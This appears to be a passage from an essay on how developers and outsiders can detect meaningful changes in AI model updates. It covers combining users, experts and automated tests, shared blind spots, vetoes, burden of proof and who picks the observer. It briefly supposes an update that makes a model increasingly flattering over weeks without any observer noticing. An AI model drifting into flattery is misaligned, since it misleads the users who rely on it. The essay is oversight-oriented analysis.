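If no single observer is good enough, a developer can combine several. As a made-up example, suppose users catch 40% of meaningful changes, experts catch 60%, and an automated test catches 80%, with false alarms on 5%, 15%, and 20% of the other updates, respectively. If the three err independently, they all miss 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 4.8% of meaningful changes, so flagging an update when any one of them raises an alarm catches 95.2%. The same method gives the other rates in the table. The last two columns apply these rates to 100 updates, 10 of which make a meaningful change.

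| Who can raise the alarm | Hits | False alarms | Real changes caught, of 10 | False alarms, of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users alone | 40% | 5% | 4 | 4.5 |
| Experts alone | 60% | 15% | 6 | 13.5 |
| Test alone | 80% | 20% | 8 | 18 |
| Any one of the three | 95% | 35% | 9.5 | 32 |
| Any two of the three | 66% | 4% | 6.6 | 4 |
| All three together | 19% | 0.15% | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Requiring two of the three observers to report a change catches more changes and raises fewer false alarms than relying on users alone or experts alone. By the usual formula, sensitivity (d') is 1.3 to 1.7 for single observers and 2.0 to 2.1 for the three combination rules. The choice among these rules mainly changes the criterion, which is about −0.6 when any one observer is enough, 0.6 when two are required and 1.9 when all three are required.

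The best rule depends on how harmful a missed change is compared with a false alarm. With these figures, letting any one observer raise the alarm does the least harm overall if a missed change is more than about nine times as harmful as a false alarm. Requiring all three to agree does the least harm only if a missed change is less harmful than a false alarm. That might be true when a greeting changes slightly, but it is very unlikely when medical advice changes.

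California's product liability rules let an injured person win under either test, at least where users are competent to judge, which favors the injured person. Fromer and Lemley's two-audience proposal would favor the defendant, because experts and consumers would have to agree before a court finds infringement. A developer that borrows a legal rule should therefore check whom it was meant to protect.

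### Shared blind spots

Real observers don't err independently. If an update makes a model more flattering over weeks of use, users may enjoy the flattery, experts may see only short transcripts, and the test may score only single replies. All three would miss the change for related reasons.

Suppose 20% of meaningful changes are invisible to all three observers. For their overall hit rates to stay the same, users must catch 50% of the remaining changes, experts 75% and the test 100%. The table compares this case with independence and with the most extreme overlap, in which experts catch everything users catch, the test catches everything experts catch, and false alarms overlap in the same way. Each cell gives hits, then false alarms.

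| Who can raise the alarm | Independent errors | 20% of changes invisible to all | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one | 95%, 35% | 80%, 35% | 80%, 20% |
| Any two | 66%, 4% | 70%, 4% | 60%, 15% |
| All three | 19%, 0.15% | 30%, 0.15% | 40%, 5% |

When the observers share a blind spot, the most cautious rule catches 80% of changes instead of 95%, and adding ten more observers with the same blind spot would not help. The other two rules do slightly better, because the observers now agree more often on the changes they can see. With complete overlap, voting has no benefit, because the three rules give the same results as the test alone, the experts alone and the users alone.

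Users and experts can also raise the same false alarm. If a rumor on social media convinces users that a model has declined, and the experts read the same posts, agreement between the two groups is much weaker evidence than it looks.

A developer can measure how much observers' blind spots overlap by making known changes in a test environment and recording which ones each group misses. If users miss 60% of the changes and experts miss 40%, both groups should miss the same 24% or so if their errors are independent. If both miss the same 35%, their blind spots overlap heavily, and it would be better to add a different kind of observer than more experts. In Russell and colleagues' study, frequent chatbot users seldom made the same mistakes, which is encouraging.

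### Vetoes, stages and separate questions

Voting treats every observer as answering the same question, but a developer can also give them different roles.

An *expert veto* can mean either of two opposite rules, and a company could truthfully advertise either one as giving experts the final say. The figures here use the rates above and treat the experts' and the test's errors as independent. If experts can block a launch that the automated test has passed, the two together catch 92% of meaningful changes, with a false-alarm rate of 32%. OpenAI's commitment to block launches on qualitative signals is this kind of veto. If experts can instead dismiss an alarm that the test has raised, the two together catch only 48% of meaningful changes, with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

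The second arrangement saves work because experts would examine only the 26 of the 100 updates that the test would flag. They would also start with a description of what had changed, so they could concentrate on whether the change was important instead of searching for it. This should make them more accurate than the 48% suggests, provided the description is right, but a model judge can report a change in the wrong direction. Experts who see only flagged updates also can't correct the test's misses. They will filter out false alarms, though, so the developer can make the test flag more updates, as radiologists do with their first check.

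A developer can also avoid voting by asking each observer a different question. A statistical test can show whether the replies have changed, a blind panel of users can show whether people notice, and specialists, together with those affected, can judge whether the change does harm. Suppose an update makes a chatbot recommend an unsafe dose of one drug. The general test detects no change, users notice nothing, and a pharmacist objects. In a vote requiring two of three, the update would go ahead. If the pharmacist is instead asked whether the advice is safe, the other two results are irrelevant to that question.

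The answers can also lead to different actions. A harmful change should be withdrawn whether or not users notice it. A harmless change that users notice may need only an announcement, or an option to keep the old behavior. The main difficulty is that somebody has to think of asking a pharmacist, so it is worth keeping a general test running and reading users' complaints.

### Who has to prove what

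When the evidence is inconclusive, as it often is, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. In the refusal example with 5,000 requests per version, the data established neither a difference nor equivalence. The update stays if users have to prove that the model changed, but if the developer has to prove that it didn't change by more than the margin, the developer must collect more data or withdraw the update.

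California's risk-benefit test divides the burden of proof. The California Court of Appeal explains that the injured person first has to show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer then has to show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A similar division would suit model updates, because developers have both versions, the logs and the money to run tests, while an outsider often cannot query the old version. But complaints alone should not shift the burden, given how often people in the photo-matching experiment reported changes that had not happened. A user might first have to produce prompts on which saved replies from the old version differ from the new version's replies, or a group of users might have to show that complaints had risen well above their normal level.

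Developers can fairly object that they make many small changes and can't collect enough data to prove equivalence on every subject. One answer is to make the burden of proof depend on what the developer claims. A developer that says "nothing has changed" should have to show it, for a stated margin and a stated set of prompts. One that says "we edited the system prompt and have not checked its effect on medical answers" has less to prove, and customers who rely on those answers would know to run their own tests. For subjects where a missed change could kill someone, though, admitting that the effect is unchecked is not enough, and the developer should have to test before launch.

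### Who appoints the observer

In an intellectual property case, the law sets the observer and neither side can replace it. Developers usually choose their own, and the choice can save them a lot of work. With the invented rates, a developer that relies on its automated test has 26 alarms to investigate per 100 updates, while one that relies on users has 8.5, about two-thirds fewer. But relying on users leaves the public with six undetected changes instead of two. The developer could defend this, perhaps sincerely, as respect for its customers' judgment.

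The developer gains even more by choosing an observer after seeing the verdicts. Suppose all three observers examine an update, and the developer publishes any verdict of "same". It then has to admit a change only when all three report one, which happens for 19% of meaningful changes if their errors are independent. A critic looking for any verdict of "different" will find one for 35% of the updates that changed nothing important. Both can mislead without falsifying anything, so the developer should name the observer, the prompts and the rule before testing, and publish every verdict.

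Appointing an outside observer helps, but every candidate has its own interests. An auditor who wants to keep a developer's business may avoid annoying it. A rival gains from false alarms, and a large customer may care only about its own tasks. A regulator has less to gain from the result but may depend on the developer for access and technical knowledge. The warning in *Nature* about elites applies to outside experts as much as to a company's own staff, so a panel should include people affected by the model as well as specialists.

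A developer could keep control of routine checks if an outside body occasionally tested its observers. The outside body would add model versions with known changes and unchanged versions to the checks, without telling the observers which were which, and publish the observers' hit and false-alarm rates. The developer could still choose a lenient observer, but its customers would know how often that observer missed changes.
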